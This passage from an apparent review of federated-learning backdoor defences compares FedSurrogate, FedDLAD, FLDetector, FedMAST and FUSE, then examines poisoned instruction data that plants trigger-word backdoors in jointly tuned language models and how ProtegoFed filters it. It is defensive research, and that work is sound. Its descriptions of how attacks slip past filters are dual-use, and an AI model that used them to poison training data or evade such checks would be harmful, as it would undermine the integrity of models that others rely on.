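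Tests on CIFAR-10 that added FedSurrogate's components one at a time also suggest a moderate benefit. Restoring suspects increased clean accuracy by 1.56 points, more than any other component, including replacement. Choosing donors by direction instead of ordinary distance increased accuracy from 85.9% to 87.9%, while backdoor success was 1.6% with both methods.

The false-positive rate depends heavily on the threshold that separates honest clients from suspects in the second stage. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the rate from 24.7% to 3.7%, and recall was 99.8% at both settings. The designers chose 0.4 using CIFAR-10, one of their test datasets, where they knew which clients were malicious. A real server would have to choose the threshold without that information.

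FedSurrogate also tolerates only a limited share of attackers. On CIFAR-10, backdoor success stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, but rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. Clean accuracy remained at 84% to 85% at the two highest shares, so measuring it would not reveal the failure.

With up to 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious, backdoor success stayed below 2.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 87.9% with 20 clients to 77.4% with 100, but accuracy under plain averaging without an attack also fell, from 89.2% to 80.0%. Most of the decline therefore came from dividing the data among more clients.

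### What replacement preserves

When the server wrongly rejects an honest client, replacement preserves only the least distinctive part of that client's update. The server replaces the critical layers with another client's and reduces the influence of the rest. The critical layers are those where clients' updates differ most, so they probably contain much of what a client with rare data could contribute to the model. For example, a hospital's images may still improve the model's general ability to recognise shapes, but what they could contribute about a rare disease is lost.

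The same clients may also suffer this loss repeatedly, as Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) found with a different filter in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*. FedSurrogate's average false-positive rates do not show whether this happens.

If the rejected client is malicious, its other layers also enter the average. In the example with four replaced models, those layers have a combined weight of 7.2%, compared with 20% under plain averaging. The risk is limited if the backdoor depends on the critical layers, but more serious if the attacker can spread it across layers that the server leaves unchanged.

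Replacement makes more sense when attackers are rare. The recall and false-positive rate in the full-trigger test on CIFAR-10 imply that about 73% of rejected updates came from attackers, so the server mostly preserved parts of malicious models. If only 1% of clients were malicious and both rates stayed the same, about 90% of rejected updates would come from honest clients.

The merging formula also does not limit the size of an update. The layer score depends only on direction, so it can miss a magnified update. In the earlier example, an attacker could regain the 5% influence it would have under plain averaging by multiplying its non-critical layers by about 2.8. A much larger factor could ruin the model even after the server had identified the attacker. Removing the update or clipping every layer before merging would prevent this. The designers tested only backdoor attacks, so their results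 do not cover this Byzantine threat.

### Tests against adaptive attackers

FedSurrogate (2026) also tests three attacks aimed more closely at the defence. The LP attack finds the layers that a backdoor depends on by swapping layers between clean and backdoored models, then poisons only those layers. In the other two attacks, the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. One trains the malicious update to match an honest update's direction in every layer. The other places the backdoor only in the layers where the malicious update already most closely resembles an honest one.

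FedSurrogate kept backdoor success at or below 2.54% against all three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But under the LP attack on CIFAR-10, its false-positive rate was 16.4%, so the 10% limit on wrongful rejections does not hold for every attack in the paper. In the same test, recall fell to 95.5% and clean accuracy to 84.7%.

Placing the backdoor in the layers where updates look most alike is a useful test of replacement, because the server is less likely to select those layers as critical. FedSurrogate still caught 99.8% of these attackers on CIFAR-10. However, the paper gives no backdoor success rate for the three attacks without a defence, so some may have been weak already. An attacker could also build a good score by training honestly for many rounds before sending a poisoned update, but the designers did not test this.

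The tests also left out the trigger-adjusting attacks A3FL and IBA, which defeated nearly every filter in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. In that benchmark, FLAME caught only 11.5% of attackers using a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, whereas it caught nearly all of them in the FedSurrogate experiments. Malicious clients trained for longer in the FedSurrogate experiments, which may have made their updates easier to recognise.

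The distributed attack was a weaker test than the full-trigger attack. Without a defence, it succeeded 46.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.8% when the same number of attackers used the full trigger. Lian and colleagues explain that splitting a trigger has often looked more powerful than it is because earlier studies compared several attackers, each with part of the trigger, with one attacker who had all of it. In their own tests, adding attackers raised backdoor success by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

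Other baselines also performed very differently than in their original tests. AlignIns compares each update's direction with that of the global model and checks whether the signs of its largest parameters match those of most clients. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) reported 1.7% backdoor success on non-IID CIFAR-10, compared with 87.8% under the full-trigger attack in the FedSurrogate experiments. Both tests had 20 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and $\alpha = 0.5$, but they used different networks and amounts of poisoning. Small changes to the defence can also matter, as backdoor success rose from 1.7% to 47.0% when Xu and colleagues left out clipping.

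### FedDLAD: reversing suspicious parameters

In 2025, Ding, Yang and Huang proposed another two-stage defence in *FedDLAD*. The server first separates trusted from untrusted clients using an outlier score based on how closely each client's model connects to its neighbours. It then examines every parameter in every update to catch attackers who remain in the trusted group and restore honest clients from the untrusted group.

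For each parameter, the server finds the lower quartile $Q_1$ and upper quartile $Q_3$ of the clients' values. It reverses the sign of any value outside

$$[\,Q_1 - \mu(Q_3-Q_1),\; Q_3 + \mu(Q_3-Q_1)\,],$$

where $\mu$ controls how strict the test is. If the quartiles are 0 and 0.4 and $\mu$ is 1.5, the accepted range is −0.6 to 1.0, so a value of 2 becomes −2.

After this correction, the server averages the trusted updates and compares each untrusted update with the average. It restores the most similar clients, up to a fixed number, if their cosine similarity is above zero. This decision uses only the current round, whereas FedSurrogate also considers a client's history.

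Ding and colleagues tested FedDLAD with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, and selected half of all clients each round. The table shows how adding each step affects results on non-IID data. Each cell gives backdoor success, then clean accuracy. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Steps | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter only | 96.3% / 87.0% | 85.6% / 88.6% | 50.0% / 73.3% |
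| With sign reversal | 1.8% / 86.7% | 1.8% / 89.3% | 8.2% / 74.4% |
| With restored clients | 3.5% / 87.7% | 0.5% / 90.4% | 4.7% / 76.2% |

Sign reversal provided most of the protection. Restoring clients raised clean accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, close to the 1.56 points in the FedSurrogate test. It also nearly doubled backdoor success on FashionMNIST from a low level, perhaps because some restored clients were malicious.

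Reversal can harm honest clients more than exclusion. If a client with rare data sends an unusually large but correct value, the server pushes the model in the opposite direction. An attacker who knows the rule might exploit it by sending the opposite of the value they want, if the update can pass the first filter. Ding and colleagues did not test such an attacker. They also reported no false-positive rate, so their gain in accuracy does not show how many honest clients the server restored.

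No direct comparison shows whether FedSurrogate or FedDLAD works better, and their published results are hard to compare. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.5$, the backdoor success rate under FLAME was 78.3% in the tests by Ding and colleagues but averaged only 1.8% in the FedSurrogate experiments.

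## FedMAST (2026): which honest clients are rejected again and again

FedSurrogate checks a client's earlier rounds before it restores a suspect. FedMAST, a backdoor defence that Subramanian and colleagues published in September 2026, relies more heavily on history. The server compares each update with updates it accepted earlier and tracks slow changes in each client's updates. The paper also reports how often the filter rejected the same honest clients, which most other papers leave out.

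### FLDetector: predicting a client's next update

An earlier defence used history in a simpler way. An honest client computes its updates from the same data in every round, so Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, try to predict them. If $g_{t-1}$ is the gradient a client sent in the previous round, the server expects

$$\hat g_t = g_{t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $H_t$ describes how gradients change as the model moves. The server estimates $H_t$ from the last ten rounds and uses the same estimate for every client. With a single parameter, suppose a client sent 2, $H_t$ is 3 and the model has since moved by −0.1. The prediction is 1.7. An honest client should send something close to that, while an attacker who flips its signs sends about −1.7.

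Each client's score is the distance between its predicted and actual updates, divided by the sum of all clients' distances and averaged over ten rounds. When the scores form more than one cluster, the server splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training. Zhang and colleagues aim to catch most of the attackers rather than all, because a robust merging rule can withstand the few that remain.

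The restart erases the damage done before detection, but makes a wrong rejection permanent. In tests on FEMNIST with 28% malicious clients, FLDetector caught every attacker. Its false-positive rate was at most 3% with Krum, trimmed mean or the median as the merging rule. With plain averaging, it was between 10% and 20% under the three backdoor attacks. At 20%, FLDetector would have excluded about 43 of the 216 honest clients from the restarted training.

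In principle, FLDetector suits clients with unusual data, because it compares each client's updates with that client's own earlier ones. A client that has only images of the digit seven sends updates unlike anyone else's, but they should still be predictable. However, the shared $H_t$ probably fits such a client less well, and detection on CIFAR-10 became less accurate once clients' data differed enough. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers, and attributes this to non-IID data.

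In FLDetector's experiments, every client also took part in every round. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the server drew clients at random, so a client's last update could be many rounds old and a poor basis for predicting its next one. This may help explain FLDetector's low recall in that benchmark.

### FedMAST's scores

FedMAST works with random selection. The server calculates 22 features of each update, covering its length, its direction, how the change is distributed over the layers, and the statistical shape of the changes within a layer. It then expresses each feature $x$ as a distance from the round's median:

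$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the values from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. If the median length is 4 and the MAD is 0.5, an update of length 7 has a $z$ of about 4.

The server combines these values into three main scores:

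- The round score measures how unusual an update is among those in the same round. The server sorts the features into five families, averages the two largest deviations in each and takes the highest average.
- The pair score combines two related features as $\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$ and takes the highest of four such pairs. One pair is the update's distance from earlier updates and the size of its change in a late layer. An attacker can keep the distance small by concentrating the backdoor in that layer, but this makes the second feature larger.
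- The historical score compares an update's features with those of updates that the server accepted in earlier rounds.

Each score has its own limit, which depends on how widely the scores vary in that round. Normally, the server rejects an update if at least two of the three scores exceed their limits.

A separate score follows slow drift. An update to one layer is a table of numbers, which mathematicians can break down into simple patterns of different strengths. The server measures how much of the total strength lies in the strongest pattern, and how evenly the strength is spread over all of them. It subtracts the first measure from the second to get a signed value $s$, and updates the client's running score $D$ each time the client takes part:

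$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,D_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,s$$

This averaging eventually reduces random variation in $s$ around zero to about 42% of its original size, but a steady push in one direction keeps its full size. Once a client has taken part five times, the server rejects its update on this score alone if $D$ is at least 0.5 and in the top 15% among clients with enough history.

This rule can also single out honest clients. If more than 15% of clients have a $D$ above 0.5, the top 15% exceed the limit even when nobody is attacking. An honest client whose data always push $s$ in the same direction will exceed the limit repeatedly, because averaging removes only random variation.

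### Cautious merging

The server also checks for two clearly separate groups of updates. If one group is at least 1.5 times as far from the accepted history as the other, the server keeps the nearer group. If the accepted updates are then much farther from the history than the rejected ones, attackers may have dominated the round, so the server selects again, starting with the updates closest to the history.

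A round counts as suspicious if the server had to take either of these steps, if too few updates passed, or if any client in the round exceeded the drift limit. In the experiments, the server merged the accepted updates from a suspicious round by taking the median of each parameter, and did not add them to the history. Between 56% and 100% of rounds under attack were suspicious, depending on the attack.

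The median limits the effect of malicious updates that pass the filter, but it also limits the influence of honest clients with unusual data, as it did in Karimireddy and colleagues' test on digits. Such a client can therefore pass FedMAST's filter and still have little influence on the model, and the false-positive rate does not capture this loss.

### Results against six backdoor attacks

Subramanian and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with fairly mild label skew. The server drew 10 clients in each of 200 rounds. FedMAST's history came from 50 earlier rounds without attackers.

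The tests included three newer attacks besides constrain-and-scale, Neurotoxin and the distributed attack. BC-Layers, like the LP attack on FedSurrogate, poisons only the layers that the backdoor depends on. The gradient-alignment attack makes malicious updates point in nearly the same direction as honest ones in every layer. 3DFed coordinates several malicious clients, some of which send decoys. The table gives average backdoor success and clean accuracy over the last 100 rounds.

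| Attack | Malicious clients per round | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | 1 | 3.5% | 16.3% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0% | 10.4% | 1.1% | 94.5% |
| BC-Layers | 1 | 0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 94.5% |
| Gradient alignment | 3 | 7.7% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 95.8% |
| Distributed | 4 | 0% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 94.4% |
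| 3DFed | 3 | 0% | 9.8% | 1.2% | 94.0% |

AlignIns and FLAME faced three of these attacks, with the same clients and the same starting model.

| Attack | Defence | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | AlignIns | 53.8% | 65.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| Gradient alignment | FLAME | 50.3% | 26.2% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
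| Distributed | AlignIns | 18.9% | 54.0% | 90.2% | 75.9% |
| Distributed | FLAME | 15.8% | 18.1% | 89.5% | 85.1% |
| 3DFed | AlignIns | 28.1% | 51.8% | 99.0% | 92.6% |
| 3DFed | FLAME | 20.3% | 19.2% | 85.3% | 87.6% |

AlignIns measures each update's angle to the global model and the share of its largest changes whose sign matches the majority. The server rejects an update if either measurement is too many standard deviations from the round's median, and clips the updates it keeps.

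Much of AlignIns's high false-positive rate probably comes from its settings, because Subramanian and colleagues set both limits at one standard deviation. On a bell curve, about 32% of values fall outside that limit, so two independent checks would reject about 53% of honest updates even without an attack. Xu and colleagues describe these limits as a way to trade robustness against clean accuracy, with tight limits for cases where robustness is the priority.

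Tight limits did not help against gradient alignment, because attackers who imitate honest updates are likely to have values near the median. AlignIns rejected 65.2% of honest updates but only 46.2% of malicious ones. In a round with seven honest clients and three attackers, these rates would raise the malicious share from 30% of all updates to about 40% of accepted ones.

FLAME rejected fewer honest clients, but it accepted half of the malicious updates under gradient alignment, and its clipping and noise did not stop the backdoor.

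FedMAST clearly did better in these tests, but it had the advantage of a clean history, which neither AlignIns nor FLAME uses. The averages come from a single run per attack, so they do not show how much results would vary with different clients or a different starting model.

### Does a filter need to catch every backdoored update?

In the run under gradient alignment, FedMAST kept backdoor success low without the perfect recall that FL-CLEANER requires. It missed 42 of 543 malicious updates, and in five rounds it accepted all three malicious ones. Backdoor success still averaged only 1.6%, close to the level Subramanian and colleagues report for the trigger on a clean model.

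In another test, accepting a few malicious updates did more harm. Subramanian and colleagues started FedMAST without any history while one client per round carried out a constrain-and-scale attack. The server needs two rounds to build a history, and it accepted the malicious update in both. Backdoor success reached 19.9% after the first round and 20.5% after the second. From the third round on, the filter rejected all 98 remaining malicious updates.

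Recall was higher in this test than under gradient alignment (98% compared with 92.3%), yet backdoor success was also briefly much higher. The attacks differ, but the way the server merges updates probably also matters. Under gradient alignment, the server used the median in 98% of rounds with attackers, which limited the influence of the malicious updates it missed. Recall therefore doesn't measure how much harm missed updates do, which depends on the attack and the merging rule.

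In a series of gradient-alignment tests, backdoor success also rose with the number of malicious clients per round, averaging about 1.2% with one or two, 3.1% with three and 8.2% with five. In the test with five, it was 14.3% in the final round, so the average understates the risk of releasing the final model. With five of the ten clients malicious, there is also no honest majority.

None of these tests included a Byzantine attack, for which FL-CLEANER makes its demand.

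### Five clients with a third of the wrong rejections

Over the six runs, FedMAST rejected 13.5% of honest updates. Five of the 100 clients accounted for 33.2% of these wrong rejections, although they sent only 6.5% of the honest updates. The filter rejected 69.2% of their updates, compared with about 9.7% for the other honest clients, calculated from these figures. At these rates, a client that takes part 20 times would have about 6 updates accepted if it were one of the five, and about 18 otherwise.

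The filter rejected updates from the five most affected clients far more often than chance can explain. Each client sent about 125 honest updates over the six runs, and the filter rejected about 87 of them. At the overall rate, it would have rejected about 17. Choosing these five clients after seeing the results exaggerates the pattern somewhat.

The pattern also appeared when Subramanian and colleagues made the clients' data more skewed. At three stronger levels of skew, gradient alignment had an overall false-positive rate of 24% to 29%, but the rate for the five most affected clients was 82% to 93%.

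The honest clients that were repeatedly rejected had fairly ordinary labels. In the most skewed test, the most common class made up 43.3% of their data, compared with 45.9% for the average client, and their mix of classes was slightly more even than average. Something other than rare classes must have made their updates look suspicious, such as the particular images they held or the amount of data they had. Subramanian and colleagues do not identify the cause.

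FedMAST's use of history may explain some of the repeated rejections. The drift score carries over from one round to the next, so a client that exceeds the limit once is likely to exceed it again. The server also ranks clients by a running record of how suspicious they have looked. If too few updates pass the filter, it reinstates those from the best-ranked clients, which puts clients with a poor record at a disadvantage.

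Wrong rejections were probably common without attackers too. The distributed attack began about 25 rounds into its run. Nearly 99% of later rounds had no errors of either kind, so most of the wrong rejections must have happened before the attack. The reported rates imply that FedMAST rejected about a fifth of honest updates in those early rounds.

### Accuracy for each client

Overall accuracy barely reflects these exclusions. In the most skewed test, it was 95.7% before the attack and 95.3% in the final round. If the test images represented all 100 clients equally, that drop could mean that every client lost about half a percentage point, or that the five most affected clients lost about ten points each while the others lost nothing.

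Wrong rejections were also unlikely to do much harm in this test. Accuracy was already 95.7% before the attack began in round 20 of the main gradient-alignment run, so the starting model had probably been trained a good deal. Other clients also held plenty of images from each class. The experiment therefore shows that the defence repeatedly excluded the same clients, but not that the model performed worse for them.

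Finding out would require testing the global model on each client's own data and reporting the results for the clients it serves worst. Subramanian and colleagues set aside a fifth of each client's data for testing, but they report accuracy only on the shared test images.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured accuracy for each client, using medical data as it was actually divided between hospitals. In one test, four hospitals trained a model to detect heart disease, with larger hospitals given more weight. Replacing the average with a weighted median reduced mean accuracy only from 74.3% to 73.8%, but accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell from 63.0% to 58.8%. The smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, no longer had any influence on the model.

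An attack's damage can be just as hard to see in the average. Malkani tested an attack in which the malicious hospital's update stayed within the normal spread of honest updates. On the heart data, it did less damage on average than any other attack in the study. Yet under the unweighted median, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 under plain averaging.

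Malkani also trained models without one hospital's data and tested them on that hospital's patients. Scores fell by up to 34.4 points on the heart data and up to 42.0 on images of skin lesions. These losses, the largest in the study, come from complete exclusion, whereas FedMAST still accepted some updates from its most affected clients.

However, low influence does not always mean low accuracy. The unweighted median halved the smallest hospital's influence on the heart model, but raised both average accuracy and accuracy at the worst-served hospital. Large clients can also lose influence. In the skin-lesion data, one centre held 53% of the images, but the unweighted median gave it less than half of an equal share of influence because its updates were unusual. An audit should therefore record both how often the server accepts each client and how well the model works for that client.

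### Filters that try to protect unusual clients

Before FedMAST, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Attack of the Tails* that defences tend to reject unfamiliar information whether it comes from an attacker or an honest client. They gave pictures of Southwest Airlines planes to one attacker, who labelled them as trucks, and to ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. CIFAR-10 contains no such pictures. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally selected one, but only when several of the honest clients took part in the same round.

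Wang and colleagues measured the effect with a ratio:

$$\text{accuracy parity ratio} = \frac{\text{lowest accuracy for any client}}{\text{highest accuracy for any client}}$$

The ratio equals 1 if the model works equally well for everyone and 0 if it fails completely for someone. In a second test, one honest client had 588 extra pictures of planes from another airline, while the other clients had ordinary IID data. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, so the model did badly on that client's planes and the ratio was low. Without a defence, the ratio was higher but the backdoor succeeded.

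This is strong evidence against Krum, which by design keeps only one update, but weaker evidence against filters that use more information. Still, Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) describe the same problem in later defences, which often reject honest outliers and accept carefully made malicious updates.

The conflict is sharper when training deliberately favours clients on whose data the model performs badly. In one method, each client multiplies its update by a power of its loss (the model's error on that client's data). If the exponent is 1, a client with a loss of 3 triples its update. A filter that measures the length of updates can then flag this client as an attacker magnifying its update.

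Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured how often the fifth of honest updates with the highest losses were rejected under seven Byzantine attacks on four datasets. A filter based on length rejected 22% to 36% of these updates, and up to 92% under the worst attack.

FUSE, the paper's own defence, is based on what an update consists of. The server uses 20 labelled examples per class to calculate how training on each class alone would change the model. It then tries to reproduce each client's update as a mixture of these changes, with no negative amounts. If an honest client has only sevens, its update should match the change for seven, however different it is from other updates. The server rejects updates that are implausibly large or that no mixture reproduces well.

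Averaged over the attacks, FUSE rejected 0% to 10% of the high-loss honest updates and 86% to almost 100% of the malicious ones. It failed against one attack on news articles, where it caught no attackers and rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates. Its theory assumes that examples of the same class look alike at every client, so it does not cover a hospital whose scanner produces unusual images.

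FUSE must also be given the number of updates to reject. Sun and colleagues set it for four attackers in a test on handwritten digits, then reduced the real number from four to none. The server rejected honest clients' updates in place of the missing attackers'. In the worst case, the high-loss clients kept 61% of their intended influence after filtering, down from 84%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so, as with FedMAST, it did not show which clients had lost influence.

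### Whether history can help

Subramanian and colleagues suggest adjusting the scores to each client. If a client's honest updates always look unusual in the same way, the server could treat that pattern as normal for that client and react only when it changes. FLDetector already compares each client with its own past, whereas FedMAST's historical score compares each client with what the server has accepted from all clients.

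Limits of this kind would have to be based on trusted updates, and a client that the server rejects most of the time has few of them. An attacker who sends poisoned updates from the start could also cause the server to treat them as normal.

When FedMAST has to build its own history, it adds only those accepted updates that look no more suspicious than the median for the round. Clients with unusual data therefore contribute little to the server's record of normal updates.

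The paper's own tests show that FedMAST's use of history helps to catch attackers, but not that it reliably protects honest clients. Under gradient alignment, removing the history reduced the false-positive rate from 23.0% to 18.2%, but recall fell from 99.7% to 67.5%. Under the distributed attack, removing the historical score raised the false-positive rate from 0% to 9.1%.

### Changing identities and adaptive attackers

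To keep a history for each client, the server must recognise the client when it returns. A fixed pseudonym is enough. An attacker who returns under a new pseudonym each time never takes part five times under one name, so the drift limit never applies.

The results for the gradient-alignment attack suggest how serious this would be. Each of the three main scores flagged fewer than 2% of the malicious updates, while the drift score flagged 89%. Without the drift score, recall fell to 29.6% and backdoor success rose to 24.1%. Subramanian and colleagues did not test attackers who change identity, which they list as a limitation.

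Even when identities are stable, the drift limit takes effect only after many rounds in a large system. With 100 clients and 10 per round, a client takes part five times in 50 rounds on average. In a system like Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, which drew 100 of 80,000 participants per round, taking part five times would take 4,000 rounds on average.

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST against an attacker who knows in general how it works. This attacker weakens the signs that the main scores measure, while keeping enough of the backdoor for it to work. FedMAST rejected all the malicious updates, and backdoor success averaged 1.0%, compared with 26.2% under FLAME and 98.7% under AlignIns. But the attacker could not see the server's limits, its stored history or the honest updates of the current round, and did not directly target the drift score.

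FedMAST (2026) leaves attacks on the drift score to future work, along with longer attacks, larger models and more skewed data. The paper also acknowledges that the defence rejects more honest updates when clients' data differ more, and that these rejections fall mainly on a few clients.

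## Instruction tuning (2026): poisoned data spread across honest clients

FedMAST and the defences before it look for clients whose updates stand out. That approach fails if the same poison has reached most clients through data they collected in good faith. Two 2026 papers examine this problem in federated instruction tuning, where organisations jointly adapt a large language model to follow instructions.

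### Tuning a language model together

After a model has learned from general text, instruction tuning trains it further on pairs of instructions and answers. In an example from *OpenFedLLM* (2024), the instruction asks for the full name of the conference ICML and the answer is "International Conference on Machine Learning". *Towards Building the Federated GPT* (2023) introduced a federated version because real instructions are often too sensitive to collect in one place.

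Sending billions of parameters back and forth every round would be slow, so clients usually freeze the original model and train a small add-on called an adapter. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It replaces a frozen table of parameters $W_0$ with

$$W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller tables. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 4, $B$ and $A$ together contain only 32,768, or 0.2% as many. Clients send only these adapters, and the server averages them.

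### Honest clients with poisoned data

Companies gather instructions from chat logs, crowdsourcing and public datasets, often without checking every example. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) show how an outsider could exploit this. They told ChatGPT to invite the user to click a malicious link whenever a question contained a word such as "Firstly", and it did. A company that later trained on this conversation would be using a poisoned example without knowing it.

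In this setting, the server and clients are all honest, and the attacker only supplies data. This undermines the requirement that a defence catch every malicious update, because no client sends one on purpose. If most clients hold some poisoned data, most updates are poisoned, so a poisoned update is typical rather than an outlier.

Sparing honest clients then conflicts with removing the poison. Suppose six of ten equally large clients each have data that is 10% poisoned. Rejecting all six removes the poison, which is 6% of all the data, but also discards clean examples that make up 54%. If all ten clients are affected, rejecting them leaves nothing to train on.

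### The backdoor as a shared signal

The February paper treats the backdoor as a weak signal that many clients send at once. It describes an affected client's update as

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{backdoor}} + \epsilon_k,$$

where $\lambda$ is the backdoor's contribution and $\epsilon_k$ is noise. The backdoor parts point in similar directions, so they survive averaging, while the noise partly cancels out. As with the small repeated pushes that can get past Krum, no single update needs to look unusual.

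To measure the signal, Zhao and colleagues estimate the backdoor's direction from the difference between the average affected update and the average clean one. They then divide the squared length of the merged update's component along this direction by the squared length of the rest of the update. This ratio rose early in training, then declined as the model finished learning the backdoor. It peaked sooner when more clients were affected.

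The peak was highest when about half the clients were affected. The researchers attribute the decline beyond that point to having too few clean clients for a reliable comparison, not to a weaker backdoor. A server could not use this ratio as a filter because calculating it requires knowing which clients are affected.

### How the amount and spread of poison matter

The experiments used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B with two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQuestions. Ten clients with IID data trained LoRA adapters for 100 rounds. The triggers were either the word "Firstly" or meaningless strings such as "tq".

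| Affected clients | Poison in each one's data | Poison in all data | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | over 60% |
| All | 2% | 2% | over 70% |
| All | 6% | 6% | about 95% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 93% to 99.5% |

Clean accuracy fell only slightly as the poison increased, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem.

Poisoned data seems to do more harm when it is spread across more clients. Poisoning 2% of the data, spread across every client, produced a backdoor at least about as effective as poisoning 4%, held by four clients. Once a client's model has learned the backdoor, more poisoned examples probably change its update very little, whereas poisoning another client's data moves that client's update in the same direction too.

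Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found something similar in ordinary, centralised training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, their attack needed more poisoned examples when these were packed densely into each training batch. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. As few as 250 documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A model trained on a large dataset can therefore be vulnerable even when only a small percentage of the data is poisoned.

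### Krum, FreqFed and FoundationFL

Zhao and colleagues tested Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and two newer defences. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) applies a discrete cosine transform to each client's model, which rewrites its parameters as a mixture of low- and high-frequency waves, and keeps only the low-frequency ones. The server then clusters the clients by the angles between these low-frequency parts and averages the models in the largest cluster.

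The other defence was FoundationFL, which Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues proposed in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025). The server chooses the update farthest from the extreme values, adds several copies of it to the clients' updates, and takes the median or trimmed mean of each parameter. If the chosen update comes from an affected client, the copies reinforce the backdoor.

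Krum and FreqFed kept backdoor success close to zero while fewer than half of the clients were affected. Under FoundationFL, backdoor success rose with the number of affected clients, as it did without a defence. All three defences largely failed once most clients were affected.

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the case where every client has some poisoned data. The experiments used 25 clients with IID data, 10% of it poisoned, and covered four question-answering datasets and four types of trigger. The table averages the results over all 16 combinations.

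| Defence | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 63.8% |
| Krum | 80.6% | 63.5% |
| FreqFed | 83.0% | 64.3% |
| FoundationFL | 68.4% | 62.9% |

Krum had no clean update to choose, and FreqFed had no clean cluster to keep.

Even with a clean majority, FreqFed's success may depend on IID data. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with non-IID data and up to four malicious clients among ten. One attack made Llama-2 give negative answers when a trigger appeared. It succeeded 92.0% of the time without a defence, 94.2% with FreqFed and 83.8% with FLAME. The non-IID data probably scattered the honest updates, which made the malicious ones harder to separate.

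Filtering by client can still work for language models when the attacker is a separate participant. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 participants who exchanged adapters without a server. One attacker's backdoor spread to participants who had never trained on poisoned data, and reached a success rate of up to 78%. In the proposed defence, participants test the adapters they receive, using their own as a trusted reference, and vote. The defence caught every backdoored adapter and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones.

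But a participant's own adapter is a useful reference only if it is clean. If every participant has trained on the same poison, the reference contains the backdoor too. CrowdGuard has the same weakness, because its clients compare other models with their own.

### How ProtegoFed finds poisoned examples

ProtegoFed looks for poisoned examples within each client's data instead of rejecting clients. It relies on the fact that poisoned examples teach the model to link many different questions to one answer, which should give their gradients a common pattern. The procedure runs once, before training:

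1. Each client calculates a separate gradient for every example, using only a small part of the adapter in the model's last layer. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each gradient, compresses the result to two numbers and clusters the examples. It sends the server the centroid, or average, of the largest cluster, calculated from the uncompressed values.
2. The server clusters the centroids from all the clients and sends back the centre of the largest group.
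3. Each client adds this centre to its data as if it were another example, clusters everything again and keeps only the examples that fall in the same cluster as the centre.

The exchange helps because a single client often has too little data to find the poisoned examples on its own. GraCeFul, an earlier filter for centralised data, caught only 47% to 79% of poisoned examples when each of ten clients applied it separately. The shared centre can also correct a client whose largest cluster is poisoned.

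A client might have no poisoned data, in which case clustering could wrongly split its clean examples. ProtegoFed therefore measures how well separated the clusters are and keeps every example if the separation is too weak.

### Detection and accuracy

When every client held some poisoned data, ProtegoFed reduced backdoor success to 0% in all 16 tests. Average clean accuracy was 64.7%, slightly higher than without a defence. The filter caught every poisoned example in 14 tests and 99.4% of them in another. For the remaining test, on the WebQA dataset, the results table gives 92.0%, although the text gives 99.1%.

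Even that test supports filtering individual examples rather than rejecting whole clients. Based on the table, the filter discarded about 3.4% of the clean examples, whereas rejecting every affected client would have discarded all of them. The filter also missed poisoned examples amounting to about 0.8% of the original data, yet the backdoor success rate was 0%. However, the attack succeeded only 21.5% of the time without a defence, so this is limited evidence that missed examples are harmless.

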